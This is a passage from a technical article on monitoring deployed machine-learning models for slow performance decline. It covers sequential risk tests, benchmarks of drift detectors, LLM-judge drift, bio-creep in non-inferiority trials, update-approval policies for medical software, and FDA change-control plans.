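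Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead of the running risk. This brings back a milder form of the same problem, because after a decline begins, the test must win back the wealth it lost on bets during a long good period. To prevent most of that lost wealth, they reduce the stake to zero while the model's average loss is below the limit. They calculate this average over a sliding window so that it responds to recent results. On satellite images, with a model trained on the first 11 years of data and tested on the last five, their method had the shortest delays of the methods with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

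### Fewer labels, or none

These tests need labels, meaning the correct answers, for at least some recent cases. Late labels matter less for slow drift than for a sudden failure. Oda found that delaying the labels by 1,000 or 2,000 cases delayed detection by exactly that many cases. In the example, a delay of 2,000 predictions would let the error rate rise by only another 0.2 points.

Scarce labels are a bigger problem, and a second model can help by estimating the missing ones. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the second model to many unlabelled cases and use a few true labels to correct its average error, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor. In one experiment they gradually added noise to images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step.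 The running risk crossed the acceptable level at step 600. A test using only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 800, and the combined method raised one at about step 760. A third method, using no labels, raised none in the period studied.

The software library GLIDE applies the same idea to weekly batches of live data. According to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), GLIDE compares the running result with a threshold fixed in advance, so the second model reduces the number of labels needed without changing the standard.

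Monitoring without any new labels requires a stronger assumption. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict from the inputs where the first will make large errors, then monitor the share of cases it flags. The second model need not be accurate, as long as it can separate most large errors from small ones. In trials on four datasets, even weak error models flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common than they were at launch.

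The method works well when a system starts to receive more of the cases it was always bad at. But the flags depend only on the inputs, so the monitor misses a decline caused by new fraud among payments that look the same as before.

### Ranking new cases against old ones

*Conformal test martingales* test for any departure from a reference set. Each case gets a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's error, and the test ranks that score among those in the reference set. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor who favours some ranks cannot expect to win. Growth in the bettor's wealth is again the evidence of change. In Prinster and colleagues' comparison, these tests detected the change in 115 to 192 cases, about as few as the restarted risk test, while also limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

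The reference set can stay fixed or grow as new cases arrive, but a growing set can absorb the change the test is meant to detect. Farran's method, PITMonitor, ranks each result among all earlier ones, so it can start without a clean baseline. After a sudden change, however, the new results gradually fill the reference set and the ranks become evenly spread again. Farran notes that detection must happen before the signal fades. A continuing decline keeps producing new evidence, but one that levels off can go undetected. PITMonitor also does not flag a model that was badly calibrated from the start, because it tests only for change.

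### Objections to a fixed standard

A common complaint is that a fixed reference raises alarms about harmless change, and this is true of monitors that compare inputs. Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of people in a medical spending dataset without making the predictions less reliable, and an ordinary conformal test still raised an alarm. Their own method, WATCH, avoided this by giving more weight to the reference cases that resembled the new inputs, while keeping the reference answers fixed. However, in Oda's reimplementation, which may differ from the original, WATCH missed three of five changes of one type and raised alarms on two of five unchanged streams.

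Measuring loss directly is a simpler way to ignore harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or at an angle consistently made the classifier much worse, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. A monitor of the images would have flagged all the distortions as drift.

Some performance measures also change for reasons largely unrelated to the model. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, the total number of early repayments set off a monitor's alarm in 69 of 116 months for the maintained model and in 70 for the frozen one. Early repayment depends heavily on interest rates, so an alarm is weak evidence that either model has got worse at telling loans apart. The slope is a better measure to test against a fixed standard.

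Old labels can also go out of date. The house-hunter who now wants holiday homes would reject an article that an old test set marks as relevant, so a system that has correctly adapted would score worse on that set. But a fixed standard can be applied to new cases. The bank can test its model against the same standard of 5% errors, using newly labelled payments each week. Old cases remain useful for detecting changes in the model, but they can't show how well it handles new kinds of fraud.

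A test set gradually loses its value when developers use it repeatedly, even if nobody trains on it directly. Suppose they test 20 versions, all with a true error rate of 5%, on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best. By chance alone, the best version's measured error rate will be about 3.7%. If they keep choosing changes by the same test, the system becomes fitted to those cases and the score becomes a worse guide to performance on other cases. Keeping some cases hidden and limiting how often developers see the results slows this fitting. Newly labelled live cases avoid it, since they did not exist when the developers made their choices.

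Finally, someone has to choose the tolerance, because no statistical method can. How many more missed frauds a bank should accept depends on the cost of those frauds and the cost of a repair. A moving reference also requires this choice. A bank that accepts "no more than one point worse than last quarter" has chosen a tolerance, but it could lose four points a year without breaking its rule. Under a fixed standard, the same tolerance allows a total loss of only one point.

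### When the measuring instrument drifts

A fixed threshold does not protect against drift if the scoring method changes. Many companies use one language model, the judge, to score the answers of another. The judge usually belongs to an outside supplier, who may replace it without notice. A more lenient replacement can hide a real decline, while a stricter one can lower the scores of a product that hasn't got worse.

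Li adds a second monitor to detect changes in the judge. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of answers. The current judge rescores one of these at regular intervals, and the monitor tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones has changed. Because the answers never change, the product cannot affect this gap, so a persistent shift suggests that the judge has changed. If both monitors raise an alarm close together, Li attributes the alarms to the judge, since its scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product. This rule would delay the diagnosis of a real decline in the product that happened at the same time.

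When Li replaced one version of a judge with another, the method identified the change in all 60 runs. It also correctly identified a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. The judge must score the fixed answers often enough, or the main monitor may attribute a change in scores to the product before there is enough evidence that the judge has changed. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer. The changes tested were sudden, so the trials do not show how the method handles a judge that drifts slowly.

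### Fixed and moving references together

Comparing a system with a fixed standard shows how far it is from an acceptable state, while comparing it with a moving reference shows whether something has just changed. Operators can run both tests on the same data, and seeing which ones raise alarms helps with diagnosis.

| Against the fixed anchor | Against recent data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
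| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough to detect |
| No alarm | Alarm | A sudden change within the tolerance, or a sudden improvement |
| Alarm | No alarm | A slow decline, or an old jump that recent data now include |
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden and harmful change |

A monitor can miss a slow decline if both of its reference periods move forward with time. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that compares each run with the past seven days to catch sudden failures. To catch slow erosion, it compares the average score of those seven days with that of the past 30 and warns if the gap reaches 1 point. If each day contributes the same amount of data, the midpoints of the two periods are 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline must exceed about 2.6 points a month to trigger the warning. A system that lost half a point a month would show a gap of about 0.2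 points, and after six months it would have lost 3 points without triggering the warning except by chance. Adding the launch score as a third, fixed reference would cover this case.

A fixed reference can also require less computation than a moving one. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used moving references on small test streams but a fixed one on a table of about 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They note that keeping the reference fixed substantially reduced the computation needed.

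### Replacing an anchor

Even a good fixed standard eventually needs replacing. The business may change, an old test set may leak, or the law may require a different measure. A person should decide on the replacement and record the decision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, treats the choice of baseline as part of a monitor's specification and notes that a written, machine-readable specification can make such decisions explicit, versioned and reproducible.

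Even with a record, a new standard may absorb the decline so far. Suppose a system had a 5% error rate on the old test cases at launch and now has 6%. The owner replaces them with harder, more current cases, on which the system has a 9% error rate. If 9% becomes the new target, it hides the one-point decline since launch. An owner who has kept the launch version can run it on the new cases too. If it gets 8% of them wrong, then 8% is the equivalent of the old standard, and the current system is already one percentage point worse.

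If the launch version no longer exists or can't handle the new task, the owner must use judgement to set a new standard. The record should include the total loss against the old standard, so later readers can tell a change of standard from an improvement. The same applies to the resets after each alarm in Oda's monitor. Its guarantee against false alarms covers only the period since the last reset, and a lifetime guarantee requires a stricter threshold after each reset.

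Another way to keep the earlier standard in force is to compare a new model with every version the owner has approved, not just the most recent one.

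## Trials of drift detectors on data with known drift

The calculations so far describe one invented system with a perfectly steady decline. Experiments can test many detectors on messier data, provided the experimenters know when the drift starts and how fast it proceeds. They usually know this because they create the drift themselves, either by generating artificial data under a rule that changes at a chosen point or by altering real data after that point.

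### How a trial scores a detector

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets, some artificial and some real. The detectors monitor the errors of a learned system, so the trial needed a learner to make predictions. The main learner, which was deliberately simple, divides the possible inputs into a grid, counts the labels of the latest W examples in each cell, and predicts the most common label in the cell where a new example falls. It was run in nine configurations with different window lengths and grid sizes, for a total of more than a thousand combinations.

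Each drift opens a detection window of W examples. The first alarm in the window is a true detection, later alarms in the same window are repeats, which the score ignores, and an alarm anywhere else is false. The overall score is

M₁ = (share of drifts detected) × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / W)

For example, if a detector finds 80% of drifts, a quarter of its alarms are false, and its average delay is half the window, it scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

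When Iovine and colleagues ranked the datasets by score, those with gradual drift were mostly among the hardest and those with abrupt drift among the easiest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which measures delay from the start of the drift. A gradual drift has changed hardly anything at that point, so even an excellent detector would lose points. No detector did best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, raised few false alarms but were slow.

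Default settings probably penalised some detectors, as Iovine and colleagues acknowledge. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* reports an extreme case among monitors of input data. At its default settings, maximum mean discrepancy, a general test for differences between two samples, missed almost all the drifts, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised correct alarms on up to 90% of the days with drift.

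A detector's performance also depends on the learner. Iovine and colleagues also tested three detectors with three standard learners on SINE Gradual, an artificial stream in which a sine curve separates the two classes. Naive Bayes is a simple probabilistic classifier. A Hoeffding Tree is a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, and a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree also replaces branches that have started to perform badly. The table gives the share of drifts that each detector missed.

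| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding Tree | Hoeffding Adaptive Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| CUSUM | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| DDM | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

False alarms varied even more. DDM averaged about 238,000 examples between false alarms with naive Bayes, but about 1,400 with the Hoeffding Tree. On an older summary score that combines false alarms, delay and misses, DDM was the best of the three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding Tree. A detector's missed-detection rate with one learner may therefore not carry over to another.

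### Gradual drift in real data

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity prices and weather records. They first shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already contained, then added a drift at a random point, and repeated this 50 times. One type of drift relabelled examples of one class as another. In the abrupt version, the change applied to every example after that point. In the gradual version, the chance that it applied to an example rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 examples. For each dataset, the researchers tuned the detectors on the other six.

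Most detectors had lower median scores for gradual drift. The table shows results for the relabelling drifts. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Recall is the share of drifts detected, except that if a detector raises several correct alarms for one drift, each alarm counts.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
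| STEPD | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ADWIN | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| HDDM-A | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| DDM | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent results with a longer history, lost little or nothing. DDM seems to have improved, but only about 6% of its alarms were correct. The tuning had probably made it so sensitive that some alarms fell inside the detection window by chance. Even SEED, the best detector for this type of drift, raised about three false alarms for every correct one.

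The scoring also favoured gradual drifts. Cerqueira and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if it came between the start of a drift and a set delay after its end. They made this delay as long as the gradual drift itself, so gradual drifts had a detection window twice as long as abrupt ones. Most detectors still did worse on gradual drift, but on three artificial data generators nearly every detector scored at least as well on it as on abrupt drift. On the SEA generator, for example, ADWIN scored 0.04 for abrupt drift and 0.54 for gradual drift. The longer window may explain part of this, because more alarms fall within it and count as correct.

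### Small changes and false alarms

Oda's artificial streams each change at a single point, so they can't show how the speed of a change affects detection, but they show what happens when a change is small. Oda tuned each detector on unchanging streams to stop its false alarms, then tested it on new streams. On streams modelled on SEA, where the threshold in a rule shifts, ADWIN missed 60% of the changes both before and after tuning. The Page–Hinkley test stopped raising false alarms only at a setting that missed all of these changes. DDM and its variant EDDM raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried.

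Oda's monitor raised no false alarms and missed no drift, with detection delays of 500 to 1,650 examples. However, this result covers only 40 runs, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, and Oda also designed the benchmark.

In all three benchmarks, detectors easily missed a change that was small over the stretch of data they compared, whether it was small in total or spread over a long time, and greater sensitivity led to more false alarms.

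Slow drift can do as much damage in the end as sudden drift, so a smaller final effect does not explain why it is harder to detect. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) compared abrupt, gradual and incremental drifts that all ended in the same state, using a classifier that never updated. Each drift reduced specificity, the share of negative cases that the classifier labels correctly, by 0.25 to 0.26. In an earlier single run, incremental drift had appeared to be the most harmful, but it was not the most harmful in any of 200 repeats. Comparisons based on one run per condition are therefore unreliable.

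### When an adaptive learner hides the drift

A detector that monitors only errors can also miss drift if the learner corrects itself. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied the adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on each prediction. Each tree keeps learning from new examples and has its own ADWIN detector. When that detector raises an alarm, the forest replaces the tree with a newer one. An outside monitor such as CUSUM adds up the extra errors and raises an alarm only when the sum reaches a threshold. If the forest recovers first, the sum stops growing and the monitor misses the drift.

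In one test, the drift raised the error rate by 33 percentage points. The monitor's allowance was 1 point and its threshold was 50, so its sum grew by 0.32 per prediction on average and would have needed about 156 predictions at the full error rate to reach the threshold. The forest recovered before then, so the monitor caught none of 100 drifts. When Minato and colleagues stopped the forest from replacing trees, the monitor caught 49. It missed the rest because the existing trees kept learning. Across the experiments, this learning accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in extra errors, and the first replacement of a tree accounted for 0.71%.

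A larger drift can be harder to detect than a moderate one, because the forest reacts faster to it. With the threshold at 25, the monitor missed every drift that raised the error rate by less than 11 points, because the evidence was too weak. It missed only 8% of drifts that raised the error rate by about 33 points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points.

The number of drifts detected depends on both the learner and the monitor. On 1,080 simulated streams of financial data, the Page–Hinkley test detected no drifts when it monitored an adaptive forest, but 932 when it monitored a single Hoeffding Tree. ADWIN detected 1,063 with the adaptive forest, because it compares the averages of two windows instead of accumulating a sum. Removing the forest's internal detectors raised the Page–Hinkley test's count to 913, but lowered the forest's accuracy after the most severe artificial shift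 from 98.5% to about 74.5%.

The opposite failure, too many alarms, occurred on real data. The INSECTS dataset contains sensor recordings of insects made while experimenters controlled the temperature. On an INSECTS stream with one gradual transition, the Page–Hinkley test raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and seven with the single tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to needless tree replacements, since a new tree makes many errors until it has learned enough.

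The SINE Gradual results only partly fit the masking explanation. DDM missed twice as many drifts with the adaptive tree as with the ordinary one, but CUSUM missed slightly fewer with the adaptive tree.

Minato and colleagues describe their tests as covering abrupt drift, although the transitions in the financial data took up to 1,000 steps. Slower drift should be even easier to mask. Suppose the learner in the earlier example updates itself and lags 2,000 predictions behind the change in fraud. Its error rate then rises from 5% to only about 5.2%, well within the CUSUM chart's allowance of one percentage point. The missing alarm hides no serious loss of performance, because the learner has kept up. But the bank would not learn that fraud had changed, which it might need to know for other reasons. Running a frozen copy of the launch model on the same cases would show the change without making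 the live system less accurate.

### Declines that are too slow to score

Each of these trials must specify when the drift happens and how soon the alarm must follow. In the trial by Cerqueira and colleagues, the gradual drifts lasted between 2.5% and 11% of the stream, after which the data settled into a new stable state. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, the gradual drifts lasted 1,000 examples out of 40,000. A bank that processes 100,000 payments a day receives 2,500 in about 36 minutes, so even the longest of these drifts would be abrupt for a monitor with daily windows.

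The scoring rules do not suit much slower declines. Under the rules of Iovine and colleagues with W = 1,000, the detection window in the earlier example would close when the error rate had risen by only 0.1 points. The CUSUM chart usually raises its alarm after that, at an error rate of about 6.2%, so the result would count as one missed drift and one false alarm.

A window that covers the entire drift, as in the trial by Cerqueira and colleagues, has the opposite fault. If the decline lasts for 50,000 predictions, a detector that raises alarms at random, on average once every 10,000 predictions, has a 99% chance of being credited with detecting it. The window also has no end if the decline is still under way.

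Researchers sometimes leave out data with incremental drift. Cerqueira and colleagues did not test it, and Minato and colleagues excluded an INSECTS stream that had it because there were no distinct points to match alarms against. There is therefore the least evidence about the slowest declines. A more suitable score would be how much performance had been lost by the first alarm, with every detector set to the same false alarm rate on unchanging data. Oda and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* already calibrate detectors this way.

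Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) make a more basic criticism in *The Window Dilemma*. They argue that the drift a detector reports results from how someone selects and divides the data, and not necessarily from the process that generates them. For example, suppose the average of a measurement rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector splits this period in the middle, the two halves have averages of about 2.5 and 7.5. If it splits near the start, the older part shows the initial state accurately, but the newer part mixes almost everything that followed. No split describes both the beginning and the end correctly, and in both cases the averages differ by only half the real change, as with ADWIN's splits.

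Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed", partly because nobody can check most alarms on real data, where the true dates of drifts are unknown. This is a strong objection to treating each alarm as the discovery of a distinct event, but a weaker one to testing whether the error rate has exceeded a fixed limit. The result of that test still depends on the measurement period, but people can check it against new labels without knowing when the drift began.

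### Whether better detection yields better models

The true dates of drift are usually unknown, so many researchers judge a detector by the accuracy of the model that is retrained when it raises an alarm. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested this substitute on artificial streams. A simulated detector raised alarms at random, and the model was rebuilt after each one. Accuracy tended to be higher mainly when the detector missed fewer drifts, but also when it raised more false alarms, so a detector that raises far too many alarms can look good. Late detection reduced accuracy less when the drift was gradual or incremental.

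Accuracy is also a poor guide to which detector is better. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, six window-based detectors all gave naive Bayes models an average score of 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5, for both abrupt and gradual drift.

Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested the assumption behind this practice. They generated 500 streams of 1,000 examples from each of four artificial sources, each stream with one abrupt drift near the middle. Three kinds of model learned continuously, and an alarm from one of three detectors reset the model. For comparison, they never reset some models and reset others exactly at the true drift.

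Detection clearly helped on the Sine streams, where the drift reversed the labels. On the SEA streams, where the drift was mild, models had higher error when the detector correctly found the drift than when they kept learning without it. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of source, model and detector, and with lower error in two. A first alarm further from the true drift was associated with higher error in 23 combinations and lower error in three. These are correlations, and an unusually difficult stream could cause both more errors and more false alarms. But a reset discards what the model has learned, which plausibly explains why it does harm when most of that knowledge is still valid.

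Vaquet and Hinder chose abrupt drift because it causes the clearest rise in error, and a smaller rise would have produced few detections to study. Their results therefore don't show whether detection helps against slow drift. If slow drift behaves like mild abrupt drift, resetting the whole model at each alarm would be a poor response to it, but an alarm could still be a reason to investigate.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that even a detector with no delay and no false alarms may not give the most accurate model, since adapting to a subtle drift can erase useful knowledge. They propose an algorithm that adjusts the alarm threshold. After an alarm, it compares a model adapted to the latest data, one adapted to slightly earlier data and one left unchanged. If the unchanged model does best over the next few batches, the algorithm treats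 the alarm as false and raises the threshold to just above the level that triggered it. On a dataset of airline flights, this reduced alarms from 36 to three and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%.

The same rule could be risky in a slow decline. There is little change within a few batches, so the unchanged model may win the comparison even though it is gradually getting worse. Each win would make the monitor more tolerant, so it would absorb the decline through its threshold instead of its reference.

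Some learners do well without any detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared models on 11 real or partly real data streams. Two of the models were forests that retrained at fixed intervals, one on recent data only and the other on all data so far. The adaptive random forest ranked best overall when it could update after every example. When it could update only as often as the two scheduled forests, one of those was the most accurate on every stream. On an INSECTS stream with incremental drift, a forest trained only at the start reached 19.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the forest that retrained on recent data.

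Regular retraining is thus a strong alternative to updating a model only when a detector signals drift, but it does not replace monitoring. If the task is getting harder or the new training data are getting worse, each retrained model may be slightly less accurate than the last, and a retraining schedule alone will not reveal the decline.

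## Simulations of approving one model update after another

An operator who regularly retrains a model must decide each time whether to replace the old version with the new one. If the new version only has to be no worse than the old one, the standard for comparison changes with each release, even if the world stays the same.

### How small permitted losses add up

No test can prove that two versions perform equally well, because measurements vary by chance. Testers instead choose a non-inferiority margin M and try to show that any loss is smaller than M. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, give the standard hypotheses for drug trials, where C and T measure how well the current and the new treatment work:

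H₀: C − T ≥ M (the new treatment is worse by at least the margin)

H₁: C − T < M (the new treatment is non-inferior)

The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for C − T, and the new treatment passes if the whole interval lies below M. A small trial gives a wide interval, so collecting too little data makes passing harder.

The same test works for software. Suppose the bank's model catches 90% of fraudulent payments, the margin is 2 percentage points, and each new version catches 1 point less than the one before. The bank tests each version on 10,000 fraudulent payments, and consecutive versions disagree on 5% of them. The standard error of the measured loss is about 0.22 points, so a typical confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1.44 points, and the new version passes because the whole interval is below the margin. Each version has about a 99.4% chance of passing, so there is about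 a 94% chance that ten in a row pass, and the tenth catches only 80% of fraudulent payments. If the bank had compared every version with the launch model, the second update would have had a 2.5% chance of passing and the third almost none.

The typical interval in this example also lies entirely above zero, so the same data show that the new version is both non-inferior and worse. This is possible because "non-inferior" only means "not unacceptably worse", and the margin determines how much worse is unacceptable. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) describes this apparent paradox for a planned safety trial of the painkiller celecoxib. With enough patients, the trial could have shown that celecoxib was both non-inferior and inferior to an older drug.

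### Bio-creep in drug trials

Statisticians call this build-up of small losses *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials and was in use by 2003. That year, D'Agostino and colleagues described how a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparator for the next generation of trials, and how repeating this can lead to comparators that are no better than a placebo.

Fleming blames lenient margins. If the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, a new one can pass a 300-patient trial with a 15-point margin even if its measured cure rate is 5.9 points lower. An antibiotic that is really 10 points worse has an 18% chance of passing. A 10-point margin reduces that chance to 2.5%, but the trial then needs 672 patients to keep a 90% chance of passing an equally good antibiotic.

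Fleming's main example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with fever and too few white blood cells. The first drug won approval in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show that it worked. The second matched the first, with a success rate of 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and the confidence interval included a loss of up to 12 percentage points. In 2001, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this evidence inadequate. Voriconazole would have passed if the allowed margin had been 15 points, and it could then have become the comparator for a fourth drug. The example is therefore a hypothetical case of bio-creep.

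It also shows why results from successive trials are hard to add up. The second drug's success rate was 49% in one trial and 30.1% in the next, largely because the trials defined persistent fever differently.

D'Agostino and colleagues consider bio-creep easy to prevent by always comparing a new treatment with the best one available, but the best treatment can itself become less effective. Fleming gives the example of the antibiotic vancomycin. If many patients now carry resistant bacteria, a new drug may match vancomycin only because neither works. An old version of a model can likewise become less accurate as the world changes. A new version that matches the old one on today's cases may still perform worse than the old one did at launch, so an operator also needs a fixed limit on the error rate.

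### Six policies for approving updates

Bio-creep could be faster in software, because developers can release updates far more often than drug companies can run trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated bio-creep in medical software. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers update approved software under a procedure agreed in advance, but had not specified the procedure.

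In the simulations, a model classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its performance measures are *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. At each time point, the developer proposes a new version. The approval policy tests each version on patients whose data arrived after the proposal, so the developer cannot have trained the model on the test cases. If the evidence is too weak, the test can continue for a few more time points.

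A new version is acceptable compared with an older one if neither of the two performance measures is more than 0.05 lower and at least one is higher. This is stricter than ordinary non-inferiority. With only one measure, every acceptable update would be an improvement, and performance could decline only through testing errors or changes in the patients. But a series of acceptable trade-offs between two measures can make both worse.

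Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- never update the first version
- approve every proposal
- compare each proposal with the first version
- compare each proposal with the last approved version
- compare each proposal with all approved versions, under a limit on the number of bad approvals (called BAC, for "bad approval count")
- do the same, but relax the limit when the model improves (called BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios")

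The reported results are averages over 50 runs of each simulation. The first simulation was designed to cause bio-creep and lasted 200 time points. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Two updates in a row therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each update was well within the margin.

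In the second simulation, which lasted 100 time points, the proposed updates improved for the first 15 time points, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten. Feng and colleagues consider this more realistic because a manufacturer is unlikely to propose only bad updates. The table shows the sensitivity and specificity of the version in use at the end of each simulation.

| Policy | Worsening proposals | Fluctuating proposals |
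|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 / 0.787 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 0.711 / 0.712 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 / 0.778 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 / 0.719 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Compare with all approved versions (BAC) | 0.778 / 0.781 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
| Compare with all approved versions (BABR) | 0.777 / 0.782 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

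When the proposals kept getting worse, the policy of comparing each one with the last approved version approved about nine updates, which together lowered each measure by about 7 points. The total loss exceeded the 5-point margin, although no single update came close to it. The other three testing policies each approved about one update and lost about 1 point. Never updating was the best policy, but only because none of the proposals was an improvement.

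The fluctuating proposals reversed the ranking of the two simple comparisons. The first version was poor, with both measures at about 0.70, so a later proposal could be better than the first version and still much worse than the one in use. Comparison with the first version therefore approved about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier gains. The model still ended 5 points above its starting level, as this comparison was designed only to keep it from falling below that level.

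Comparison with the last approved version worked well here, probably because a proposal that is worse on both measures can pass that test only by chance. It approved about three updates and reached 0.80. The size of its lead over comparison with the first version depends partly on when the simulation stopped, which was during a declining phase. The lead was about 5 points at the end and about 2.5 points averaged over the whole period.

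Whether it is better to compare an update with the first version or the last approved one therefore depends on which updates developers propose, and nobody knows that in advance. Comparing each update with all approved versions did well in both simulations. The comparison with the first version limits the total loss, and each improved version raises the standard for later updates.

### How the error budget works

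Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. If a policy makes no bad approvals, the model never falls more than 0.05 below its best approved level on either measure, however many updates there are. The BAC policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points.

Each proposal uses part of this budget, and that part becomes available again once the proposal's tests fall outside the window. With one proposal per time point, splitting the budget evenly gives each proposal a false-approval rate of about 0.013, compared with 0.05 for the simpler comparisons.

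Testing against many old versions does not divide the error budget further. The policy compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first, then with each newer one, and stops at the first failure. A proposal can be wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of that is at most the error rate of a single test, however many old versions there are.

The guarantee applies to each window, not to the product's whole lifetime. Over 200 time points, it would allow about 2.5 bad approvals on average, although the first simulation produced none. A single budget for the whole lifetime would give a stronger guarantee, but it would gradually run out, leaving later updates with almost no chance of approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

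BABR enlarges the budget each time a version proves superior to the previous *benchmark*, which is the last version that passed this same test. Ordinary approvals do not enlarge the budget. If they did, a developer could enlarge it by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other.

### The price of slower approval

Strict tests also delay good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of patient data, so the proposals generally improved. The launch model was poor, with a sensitivity of 0.574. After 40 time points, sensitivity had reached about 0.95 under every policy that allowed updates, but at different speeds. Average sensitivity over the period was 0.922 under the policy that approved every proposal, 0.840 with comparison against the last version, and 0.825 with BAC.

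So most of the delay came from testing at all, and the stricter error budget added relatively little. But a 10-point difference in average sensitivity means many missed diagnoses. If a launch model is weak and its developer is likely to improve it quickly, a cautious approval policy can do more harm than the bio-creep it prevents.

In a fourth simulation, each proposal was 4 points better than the version in use on both measures. After 20 time points, all the policies that allowed updates had again reached the same level, about 0.80. The average was 0.753 with BAC, 0.757 with BABR and 0.770 with comparison against the last version. The larger budget that BABR gained from improvements therefore offset only a small part of the delay.

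### When the ranking of versions changes

These results assume that the patients stay the same. In a final set of simulations, performance rose and fell over time in a regular wave, and every proposal was on average worse than the approved version. If all versions rose and fell together, BAC still worked, because the proposals were worse at every moment.

BAC failed when the waves were out of step, so that a proposal was temporarily better whenever the approved version was at a low point. The proposal passed the tests, which used recent data, and the ranking then reversed. At the end of the simulation, sensitivity was 0.633 with BAC and 0.773 with no updates. Much of this gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, but average sensitivity was also lower with BAC, at 0.687 compared with 0.712.

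Keeping every old version as a reference does not help here, because all the comparisons use the same unrepresentative data. In the journal version of the paper, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) recommend tracking a moving average of the performance of all proposed versions and checking that their order stays stable. If the order changes, it is unclear what counts as a bad approval, because a version that is worse than another this month can be better the next.

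### Rules for medical devices

The FDA's proposal has since become part of US law. In December 2022, Congress added a section on *predetermined change control plans*, which the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) cites as its legal basis. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the agency authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

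FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for an AI-enabled device have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) says the methods should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not legally binding, but Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a change needs a new submission if it is not in the authorised plan or cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

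According to a summary of the guidance by The FDA Group, a private consultancy, the manufacturer's impact assessment should compare the original device with versions that each include a single change, and should also discuss the cumulative impact of all the changes. The discussion of cumulative impact is essential because ten changes could each lower performance by 1 point when tested separately against the original, and by 10 points together.

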